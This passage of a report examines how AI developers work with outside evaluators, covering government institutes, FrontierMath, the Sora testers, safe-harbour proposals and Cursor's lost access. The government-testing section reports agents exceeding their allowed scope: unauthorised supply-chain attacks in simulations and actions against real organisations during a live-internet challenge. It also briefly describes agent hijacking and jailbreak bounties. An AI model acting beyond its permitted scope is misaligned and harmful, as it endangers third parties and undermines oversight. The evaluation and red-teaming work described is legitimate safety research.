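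- OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the chain of thought of the monitors, the models that OpenAI uses to watch for misuse

OpenAI also switched off some of its defences during tests so that AISI could probe each one separately, and it stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers. The teams met roughly every week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by fixing product faults, changing how it enforced its policies and retraining its filters. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end.

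The American institute received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a person's behalf, and later tested the released product. It found two vulnerabilities that attackers could combine with a method of hijacking the agent to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

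This is the company's own account, written to show the partnership at its best, but it includes enough specific failures to be credible. It also helps explain why a developer would want more of this cooperation, since the testers' findings improved a product that OpenAI was selling. An evaluator who asks whether a model should be released at all is less useful commercially.

### The American institute's new mission

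The US institute kept testing AI models after the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, though many had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A Commerce Department spokesperson told the news site Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

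Neither NIST nor the spokesperson said which clauses had changed. NIST's 2024 announcement discussed safety risks, ways to reduce them, and feedback to the companies, given together with the British institute. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* instead emphasizes national security and the state of international competition in AI, and does not mention Britain. The two institutes nonetheless kept working together, and in 2026 they assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

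The core promise of access before and after release remained, and CAISI gained more power to use that access. Developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. It can test in classified settings, and experts from other parts of government can take part. CAISI counted more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, but it did not list them. Its announcement describes feedback to companies and a clearer understanding within government, but includes no commitment to publish results. The public therefore has to trust officials as well as the developer about the models that CAISI tests in private.

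Axios also reported that CAISI's new director, Chris Fall, replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who had reportedly been forced out after four days. Companies that sign agreements with a government agency risk having its leadership and measurement priorities change with little warning.

### The tests of 2026

UK AISI publishes much more about individual models, and most of what is known about government testing in 2026 comes from its work. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the institute described its evaluation of the model as pre-deployment testing. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

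The main evidence was a simulated 32-step attack on a network, which AISI estimated would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, The Decoder reported. Its performance was still rising when it reached AISI's limit on computing effort, so the result may understate what it can do. Anthropic then gave the institute a newer checkpoint, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Both results were public by mid-May. AISI was thus able to continue from one model to the next, which Adan and colleagues had listed as a condition of independent evaluation.

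AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulations. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its own safety framework (*Safety overview*, 2026). UK AISI found that in simulations Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) without permission more often than OpenAI's previous models did. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra still did this in a minority of cases when the instructions spelled out the limits of the task.

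The attacks were simulated, so they harmed nobody, but the institute published the finding on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release.

Two months earlier, on 28 July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models and gave them live internet access. In 10 of the runs, an agent went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber classifiers, the filters meant to prevent misuse, AISI had disabled for the test. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and later changed its security. In its own account, OpenAI noted that the prompt had told the agents which networks were in scope and that AISI had opened the internet connection so that the agents could work more like human attackers.

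Developers who resist giving outsiders unfiltered models can now cite a real example. Yet neither company is known to have cut AISI off. The institute published the Astra results two months after the incident, and in October it published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

### Whether a state gets more reliable cooperation

Government institutes have had steadier access to models before release than METR had. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes models to test in late 2024, and by May 2026 five large American developers had agreements with CAISI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the five as every major American frontier lab, which left out Meta. In 2026 METR saw more of what happens inside companies, including how they supervise their own agents, though AISI has also been testing some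 developers' internal monitoring systems.

The threat of law explains only part of this. Britain gained deep access to OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, after its plans to regulate AI had reportedly been delayed as the government moved closer to Washington's hands-off approach. Britain was not OpenAI's home government and had little power over the company, but it could offer skilled testers and national security expertise, both of which OpenAI cited when it explained the partnership's value. In the earlier formula, Britain had raised *v*, the value of continued cooperation, without adding much of a penalty for ending it.

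The American government has more leverage because it is also a customer, but its departments do not act as one partner. In early September 2026 the commerce secretary said "we trust Anthropic", while a Pentagon official still called the company a "supply chain risk", according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). A developer in that position may want to keep the Commerce Department's testers happy for reasons that have little to do with the tests.

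States also have people who can complain about a developer without risking an evaluator's access to its models. Members of Parliament, who had no such access to lose, protested over Gemini 2.5 Pro in a letter, while AISI went on working with Google. In December 2025, a little over three months after the letter, the institute signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

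## FrontierMath and the mathematicians who were not told who paid

METR and the government institutes knew which company they were dealing with, but many of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems for testing AI models, did not know that OpenAI was paying for their work and would own it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies how fast AI is improving, recruited them. OpenAI made its promises to Epoch, and the mathematicians had to rely on what Epoch told them.

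### Why the problems had to stay secret

If a mathematics problem was in a model's training data, the model may repeat the answer without being able to work it out, so a test of reasoning needs problems the model has not seen. Epoch therefore paid mathematicians, reportedly $300 to $1,000 a problem, to write new ones, and kept nearly all of them unpublished. More than 60 mathematicians took part in the first round and signed non-disclosure agreements covering the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

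A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The model can reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, so Epoch can grade it automatically. The first set had three tiers of difficulty. About a quarter of the problems were at the level of school olympiads, half were harder, and the last quarter were the very difficult problems that made the test famous.

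A developer that holds the problems can benefit without training on them. Researchers try many changes to a model and keep those that raise its scores, so a hard test they can run at any time helps them choose. If Epoch alone held the test and ran it only on finished models, the developer would get one score per release. A reader made this argument in a comment on the LessWrong post *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*. Another doubted that the advantage was large, because OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself with little delay.

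### The contract and the o3 announcement

Epoch approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. The technology investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the main terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it cannot show the problems or answers to anyone else unless OpenAI agrees in writing. Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly as a sponsor.

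Epoch asked for that permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024. OpenAI did not grant it in time, so the first versions of the paper did not mention the company. On 20 December OpenAI presented its o3 model and said it had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. That day Epoch added a line to the paper thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", without mentioning who owned the problems or who could see the answers.

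In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch, writing on LessWrong as "Meemi", complained that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's funding. TechCrunch reported the complaint in *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, at first blamed the contract for Epoch's failure to tell the mathematicians about OpenAI's funding. But according to Epoch's fuller account a few days later, the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that "an AI company" was sponsoring the work, and Epoch had failed to do so consistently. The contract explains why the mathematicians were not told OpenAI's name, but not why many of them were not told there was a sponsor at all.

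OpenAI may have had an ordinary commercial reason for the clause, since a company preparing a launch may not want rivals to know which tests it is working towards. That reason hardly applies to the contributors. They had already signed confidentiality agreements, so OpenAI could have let Epoch tell them in confidence.

### What OpenAI could see

Besiroglu acknowledged that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. In its fuller account, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had all 300 problems and would have the solutions to all but 50. Epoch would keep those 50 solutions to itself so that it could test OpenAI's models on questions whose answers no developer had.

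The held-out set did not exist when OpenAI announced the o3 score. Besiroglu's first statement had given the impression that it was ready, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, then clarified that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI had reported its result accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for the result until it had run its own test.

OpenAI's promise not to train on the material protected the value of the test, but it was only verbal. Epoch had agreed to formal terms on ownership, on sharing the problems and on naming the sponsor, all of which protected OpenAI. A written promise would have been hard to check, because outsiders cannot inspect a company's training data, but it would have given Epoch a definite text to quote or sue over. As Besiroglu described it, the promise covered only training and left open whether OpenAI could use the problems to choose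 between versions of a model.

Paul Romer, a Nobel laureate in economics, argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the held-out set was inadequate even in principle, because OpenAI would own and see the wording of every problem, including the 50 whose solutions Epoch kept. He thought a proper test would use problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. He had a point, since a company with the questions can pay someone to solve them. But that would be deliberate cheating, whereas solutions in OpenAI's possession could slip into training data by accident.

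Epoch went further for Tier 4, the harder set that followed. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives exact figures for both sets. It also reports how GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model, scored on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and on those whose solutions it does not have.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished problems | 290 | 48 |
| Problems OpenAI can read | 290 | 28 |
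| Solutions OpenAI can read | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI has the solutions | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score where it does not | 42% | 55% |

On Tier 4, Epoch withholds 20 problems entirely, which is the arrangement Romer wanted.

### How far to trust the scores

OpenAI denied having gained anything from its access. Effective Altruism Forum user bruce reproduced a reply in which Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said that FrontierMath had not guided the development of o1 or o3 in any way. McAleese said OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had fixed the training data, and looked at o3's results only after it had picked the version to announce.

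The denial is specific, and the dates make it plausible, since Epoch hired Glazer to work on the benchmark only in September 2024. But nobody outside OpenAI checked it, and it covers only those two models. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that OpenAI had not yet answered Fortune's question about training. The headline quotes Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI progress, on the presentation of o3.

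Results since then on held-out problems give little sign of cheating. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro, another OpenAI model, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. About three would be expected if access made no difference. GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the unseen Tier 4 problems than on the rest of the tier. It did worse on the held-out part of Tiers 1–3, but Epoch found neither gap statistically significant.

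The comparison is too small to be conclusive for Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI lacks solutions to only 53 problems. By a rough calculation, chance could plausibly explain any difference between the two scores smaller than about 15 percentage points. The held-out set can therefore reveal wholesale memorisation but could easily miss a five-point gain, which is enough to change which company leads.

The o3 score had other weaknesses unrelated to who paid. Epoch took no part in OpenAI's test, which used a version with 180 problems, while Epoch's own later tests used 290. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that Epoch's results may have differed from OpenAI's because of the change of problems, better software around the model, or more computing power. OpenAI also did not say how many of the solved problems were easy. Of the problems that Glazer had seen models solve by late December,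 about 40% were from the lowest tier and only 10% from the highest, according to a reader's quotation under the LessWrong post.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later Epoch released a corrected version, with 135 problems fixed and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The errors had made models look weaker than they were, and for most models this effect was probably larger than any that OpenAI's access could explain. Secrecy may have let the errors last longer, because outside mathematicians could not check the problems.

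Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected test at its release, scoring 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI was the only developer with access to the private problems, but any advantage this gave it did not keep it in the lead.

### What the contributors lost

The mathematicians had a separate grievance, which no later test of the scores could resolve. Those who did not want to work for OpenAI had lost the chance to refuse, even if the company kept its word on training. Their informed consent would not have made o3's score any easier to verify.

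Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, wrote on X that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to FrontierMath had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access to it. Most were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known, TechCrunch reported.

Six people are at most a tenth of the contributors, and nothing suggests that Hong chose them at random. People who felt misled also had more reason to talk to her. The six were answering a hypothetical question through an intermediary during a public row, and being unsure whether they would have contributed is much weaker than saying they would have refused. Her account is decent evidence that some important contributors were uninformed, but very weak evidence of how many would have stayed away.

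In the discussion under *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, one contributor wrote that they had guessed from the start that an AI company, probably OpenAI, was behind the project. This mathematician thought the work compared badly with their other research because it might do more to improve AI than to make it safer, and drafted an email withdrawing from it. They never sent the email, and in hindsight thought staying had been right because they had learned from working on something with a direct impact. So at least one contributor nearly left over a company's involvement that Epoch had not made clear, and those who did not guess it could not make the same choice.

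Contributors may also have lost money. A mathematician may accept less from a nonprofit that wants to inform the public than from a company building a commercial product, and contributors who thought they were helping such a nonprofit could not ask for a commercial rate.

Leaving afterwards would have achieved little for the problems already written, because OpenAI owned them. Epoch alone could not return them or stop OpenAI from using them, but it could treat future contributors better.

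### Epoch's apology and its new terms

Epoch accepted most of the blame. "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent," Besiroglu wrote, adding that the mathematicians had most deserved to know. Epoch contacted contributors individually and committed to letting every future contributor learn about industry funding and data access before agreeing to take part. It also committed to telling the public, without being asked, who had sponsored a benchmark and who could see it.

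Epoch's conduct since then matches the commitments fairly well. It told applicants on the website for its 2025 Tier 4 gathering that OpenAI was the funder and could use the problems for evaluations, apart from a held-out set. It now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on its benchmark pages. When xAI paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model, Epoch disclosed the payment, signed no non-disclosure agreement, and said that it publishes all results however the model performs.

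These commitments bind Epoch, not OpenAI. A developer that wants to stay anonymous can still ask another contractor to accept the terms Epoch now refuses.

### Whether the mathematicians came back

Epoch needed the mathematicians because only a small group of people in the world could write problems as hard as those in Tier 4, according to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*. OpenAI had already commissioned the harder problems when Epoch apologised, so anyone who objected to the company could immediately decline to contribute.

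Epoch still filled the set after the dispute had reached the press. It invited several dozen mathematicians to Berkeley on 17 and 18 May 2025, paid for their travel, and asked each to bring a problem based on a method from their own research. The event's website stated OpenAI's role. The mathematicians worked with colleagues in the same field to make the problems harder for AI. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* lists Ken Ono, a prominent number theorist, and Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, among the judges. By July, Epoch had 50 Tier 4 problems.

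OpenAI's money did not put off enough mathematicians to stop the project, but it is much less clear whether the original contributors returned. Epoch's symposium page mentions two graduate students, Nikita Gladkov and Alexander Zimin, who had been involved with FrontierMath, but does not specify which part they worked on. There appears to be no public count of people who wrote for both the original set and Tier 4. No contributor seems to have publicly announced a withdrawal, but mathematicians who disliked the arrangement could simply not apply. Tier 4 shows that Epoch could recruit willing experts once it told them who was paying, not that the earlier contributors would have agreed.

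The corrections of June 2026 do not help either, because Epoch's changelog counts the problems it fixed without identifying who fixed them.

Epoch changed both the ownership and the disclosure for its next set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which asks for solutions to questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. A grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the pilot, and Epoch owns the set outright. The questions are public. Epoch sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check whether a proposed solution works, and in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* it committed to offering everyone access on the same terms. A buyer whose model solves a problem must notify Epoch and the mathematician who proposed it, and all three share the right to publish the solution. Contributors remain free to work on their own problems.

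Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI was the only buyer when the full set came out in July 2026. Epoch still depends on OpenAI for some of its income, but OpenAI now buys something that others can buy too. Epoch could afford this partly because it had other money. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists large grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and one of $70,000 for FrontierMath itself two months after the apology.

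Established mathematicians agreed to work on these terms. Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik joined the editorial board that reviewed the open problems. Bloom then chose the 68 unsolved questions, all posed by Paul Erdős, for FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch released on 1 September 2026. Epoch published the questions and all the code for running the test. Models cannot have memorised the answers, because nobody had any as of August 2026, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Epoch can later exclude problems that someone solved before a model's training data ends. In the official run, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had shared with Epoch before release solved two of the 68. Because Epoch kept no problems secret, OpenAI had no privileged access to the test, and there was no hidden arrangement for Bloom to discover afterwards.

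## The Sora testers and researchers who test without a contract

Unlike many of FrontierMath's contributors, the artists who tested Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video model, knew they were helping OpenAI. In November 2024 some of the artists decided that the terms were unfair and shared their access to the unreleased model with the public. Other independent testers have no special terms. They open an ordinary account, try to make the model misbehave, and hope that the developer does not ban them.

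### Three hours of public access

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024 and gave early access to about 300 artists, by the artists' own count. On 26 November a group of them protested by setting up a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where anyone could use Sora. Jake Elwes, an artist who helped organise the protest, wrote in a statement two weeks later that visitors made 217 videos in the three hours before OpenAI ended the access (*Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, 2024). The group had shared a connection to the model but not its code or weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so OpenAI could cut off access itself.

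In the open letter that went with the page, the artists wrote that OpenAI had invited them as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". Red teamers attack a system to find its flaws. The artists said that hundreds of them were in practice testing for bugs, giving feedback and doing experimental work without pay, while OpenAI would choose a few through a competition and screen their films. They thought this was a poor return compared with the publicity OpenAI gained. They also complained that they needed OpenAI's approval to share any output. They concluded that OpenAI wanted them for "art washing", to persuade the world that Sora was useful to artists.

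In Fortune's *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024), an OpenAI spokesperson said that taking part was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback or use the tool, and that hundreds of artists had helped the company choose features and safeguards. The spokesperson said OpenAI had offered them free access and would keep supporting them through grants and events. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), OpenAI required only that artists use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details.

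The two accounts are mostly compatible. OpenAI did not claim to have paid the testers for their work, and the artists, who did not claim that it had promised to, objected mainly to the terms themselves. OpenAI's defence that nobody had to do anything is fair for each artist individually, but the company also credited the group with shaping the product's safeguards, and it already paid bounties to outsiders who found certain security flaws.

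The approval rule matters more for safety than the pay does. A company has good reason to check clips from an unreleased model, since a disturbing one could spread before the safeguards are finished. But the rule also lets the company hold back a clip because it shows a fault, so the public cannot treat the testers' published work as evidence about the model. OpenAI's reply to Fortune did not address the rule, and the artists gave no example of a clip that OpenAI had refused.

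### What happened to the testers and to Sora

OpenAI said it had "temporarily paused" access while it looked into the leak, and The Decoder reported that it had apparently blocked all the early users. Fewer than 20 names appear under the letter, along with an unknown number of anonymous testers. Many artists may therefore have lost access over a protest they had not joined.

The protesters expected to lose their access, and Elwes writes that they gave up the model and any future OpenAI projects. In Hirschman's terms, they chose exit and voice at once, using up their access to make the complaint heard. The protest got them international press coverage but little leverage, because OpenAI had hundreds of other testers and was close to a release. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI released an updated version, Sora Turbo, ten months after the first preview, which means within weeks of the protest.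 There appears to be no public account of whether OpenAI reopened the artists' programme before then or changed the approval rule. The leak also gave OpenAI a reason to trust its next group of testers less.

OpenAI released a second version of Sora with its own app in September 2025, then announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the product. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), Sora was using a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it, and OpenAI wanted to concentrate on fewer products. The research team moved on to simulating the physical world for robotics, a spokesperson said in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for businesses that connected their own software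 to Sora. OpenAI was still adding features for those businesses on 12 March, according to TechInformed (2026). None of these explanations mentions the artists, who had protested almost 16 months before OpenAI announced the closure.

### How an account rule deters research

Researchers who test public models without an agreement have no programme to leave, but they can lose their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a proposal that is the usual starting point on this subject, explains how a developer's ordinary rules put these researchers at risk. A researcher testing whether a model will write hate speech has to ask it for hate speech, but the usage policy forbids requests for harmful material. Breaking that policy also breaks the terms of service, which let the developer close the account or sue.

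Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work. Midjourney, an image-generation company, did this most often. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, but they describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who showed that Midjourney could reproduce copyrighted images. The company repeatedly suspended him without warning or refund, which cost him hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, making it hard to open new accounts.

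The threat of losing an account can deter researchers even when enforcement is loose, as the same researchers thought OpenAI's often was. In the formula from the first section, let *p* be the chance that the developer leaves the account alone, and *d* the loss if it does not. A researcher usually needs the same account for other projects, so *d* is large compared with *b*, the gain from one study. With illustrative values of *b* = 2, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 8, *p* must be at least 8.5/10, or 0.85, so a researcher who sees an 80% chance of being left alone should not start. If a promise of reinstatement cut *d* to 2, the threshold would fall to 0.625 and the study would go ahead.

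Fear also changes the research that people do carry out. In informal discussions with peers, Longpre and colleagues heard of researchers who chose milder attacks, or who shared findings only with close contacts because nobody had told them what they could publish. Others waited to see what happened to whoever went first. Much of the work focused on Meta's Llama models, which researchers can run on their own computers, so no company can suspend their access. The Sora protesters similarly urged artists to use open-source video tools. Testing Llama helps only up to a point, because it does not show whether ChatGPT's filters work.

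### A legal and a technical safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. One, the legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue anyone who tests a company's models in good faith and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. Without it, a developer in the United States could bring a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI did argue that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

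The promise would not prevent criminal charges, and some requests to an image generator are crimes whatever the reason for making them. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers, but Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other firms, says that policy does not necessarily cover all AI research.

The technical safe harbour covers account suspensions, because a company can shut out testers without suing them. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith testers, would reinstate those it suspended by mistake, and would run an appeals process that outsiders could see. It would also promise not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let universities or nonprofits vouch for who counts as a researcher. Each institution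 would hold its own access keys and answer for any misuse. Meta already used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

Under Longpre and colleagues' proposal, the protection depends on what a person did, judged afterwards, so malicious users couldn't keep it just by calling themselves researchers. Someone who harms others, breaks the law or publishes a dangerous flaw without giving the company the agreed time to fix it, usually 90 days, loses the protection and faces the same penalties as before.

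This answer works well for the legal promise, because a court has time to look at the evidence, but less well for the technical one. A developer that sees an account asking for help with a pathogen has to decide at once whether to block it, and cannot take back the model's reply by banning the user a month later. Vouching for researchers in advance solves that problem but revives another. Longpre and colleagues complained that access programmes favoured people with connections inside the companies, and a researcher whom no university will vouch for would still be excluded. The appeals process seems easier to defend, since it takes some staff time and gives a malicious user very little.

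### What developers have adopted

OpenAI was the first developer to respond to the proposal, extending its existing safe harbour for security research to cover "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety after reading an early draft. Longpre and colleagues thought the new wording was ambiguous. Four of the seven developers they reviewed (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere) had some form of researcher-access programme. These programmes could offer free credits or deeper access, but the companies chose whom to admit, and applicants might never hear back.

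More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. That June, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who had helped write the proposal, put the case to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024). Nearly a year after the letter, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer with comprehensive protections. Several of the same researchers wrote the Stanford brief, so it does not independently confirm their view. But it does point to companies' uneven record on a public commitment, the July 2023 White House pledge to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

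In January 2026 HackerOne published its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard text that any company using its platform can choose to adopt. The adopting company agrees not to take legal action over good-faith AI research on its own systems, and gives that research a limited exemption from conflicting terms of service. The statement covers attempts to bypass a model's safety training, which HackerOne's older statement for ordinary software did not address. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no leading AI developer that had adopted the statement, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic controlled outside research more tightly.

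Those two companies have instead expanded their bounty programmes. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for risks that are not conventional security flaws, such as a hidden instruction on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent. The table compares it with three other programmes. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.

| Programme | Who can take part | What it covers | Jailbreaks |
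|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | The public | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | Excluded |
| OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Biological misuse | Included |
| Anthropic's bounty on HackerOne | Researchers who follow its rules | Infrastructure and code | Excluded, but Anthropic accepts reports by email |
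| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Accepted participants | Filters against dangerous biological answers | Included, for up to $35,000 each |

The bounty programmes open to anyone exclude jailbreaks, and those that pay for jailbreaks choose who takes part. Choosing participants is sensible in biology, where Anthropic has to give them a list of harmful questions, but it leaves other researchers without a programme that covers jailbreaks. The main consequence for them is that they will not be paid, though a safe harbour tied to a programme's rules may not protect work outside those rules either.

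Anthropic also reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith, though it generally presumes so if the researcher follows its policy. Longpre and colleagues had called that clause, which Meta also uses, the most important thing to change, because it lets a company judge the researcher whose findings make its product look bad. Anthropic is more accommodating about publication. It supports researchers' right to disclose their findings and asks to coordinate the timing.

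By 2025 the discussion covered where researchers' findings should go as well as how to protect researchers. California's governor had commissioned a group of scholars to advise on policy for the most advanced models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote, backed a safe harbour and called for clear rules on which systems outsiders may test and how much notice they must give a developer. It also called for a way to pass each finding to everyone it affects, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and a business that has built a product on the model may need to act too. The report did not endorse any particular bill, and its proposals for reporting do not by themselves oblige developers to do anything.

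### The studies nobody starts

The Sora protest left a record consisting of a date, a signed letter and 217 videos. The artists could make that record because OpenAI had given them access that they could give up. A researcher who reads the terms of service and picks another subject leaves no such record, so the developer does not know that it has lost a tester and does not count the researcher among the partners who have withdrawn.

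Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they spoke to people who had gone ahead with safety research and missed those whom the rules had deterred. They cannot say how many were deterred, though asking researchers directly can give a rough count. They cite a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue. That figure covers only people who had already begun or planned a project and were willing to say why they gave it up.

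## Deployers: Cursor, the US Defense Department and suspended access

Deployers usually lose more than independent testers when a developer cuts them off, but as paying customers they also have more bargaining power. In 2026 OpenAI moved to cut off Cursor, a coding tool that had offered OpenAI's models for nearly four years, and the US Defense Department dropped Anthropic.

### What deployers do for safety

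A developer sees the requests that reach its model but often knows little about who sent them or why. A request to find weaknesses in a program may look the same whether the sender owns the program or wants to break into it. A company that deploys the model to its own staff can usually tell the difference. It can also decide who may use the model, require a person to approve risky actions, and remove users who break the rules. If the model does something harmful, the deployer is often the first to notice and can tell the developer what happened.

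OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it typically relies on a custom contract with a large partner to secure compliance with its terms and make sure that the integration "provides for safety at scale". The company did not describe what such a contract requires.

Deployers need steady terms and fair notice to plan, and these also help the developer learn about incidents. A deployer that reports an incident may be admitting that its own users broke the rules, and it will be slower to report if it could lose access to the model as a result. But a developer that promised never to withdraw access could not stop a deployer from misusing the model. A contract can settle this conflict by fixing a notice period and listing the events that let either side leave.

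### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor is an editor in which programmers work with AI models from several companies. In June 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, announced that it would buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in shares, and it completed the purchase on 14 August. SpaceX had already absorbed Musk's AI company, xAI, in February, so the purchase put Cursor, an OpenAI customer, under the ownership of an OpenAI rival. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with OpenAI's Codex and similar products, and had been training a model jointly with Cursor for months.

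On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract. The main reason it gave was that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, "based on our experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath earlier in the year that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX.

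OpenAI also cited Astra, which it was about to release, and said it had a new level of accountability for making sure customers used the model within its terms.

The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel only within a limited time after a change of ownership. If it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it would have lost the right to cancel. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, 76 days after the announcement, which was the longest notice the contract provided. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Cursor could choose an earlier date. Until access ended, OpenAI would keep supplying its existing models but no new ones.

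Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied the same day that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". He said OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's traffic and that the two companies were talking, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less".

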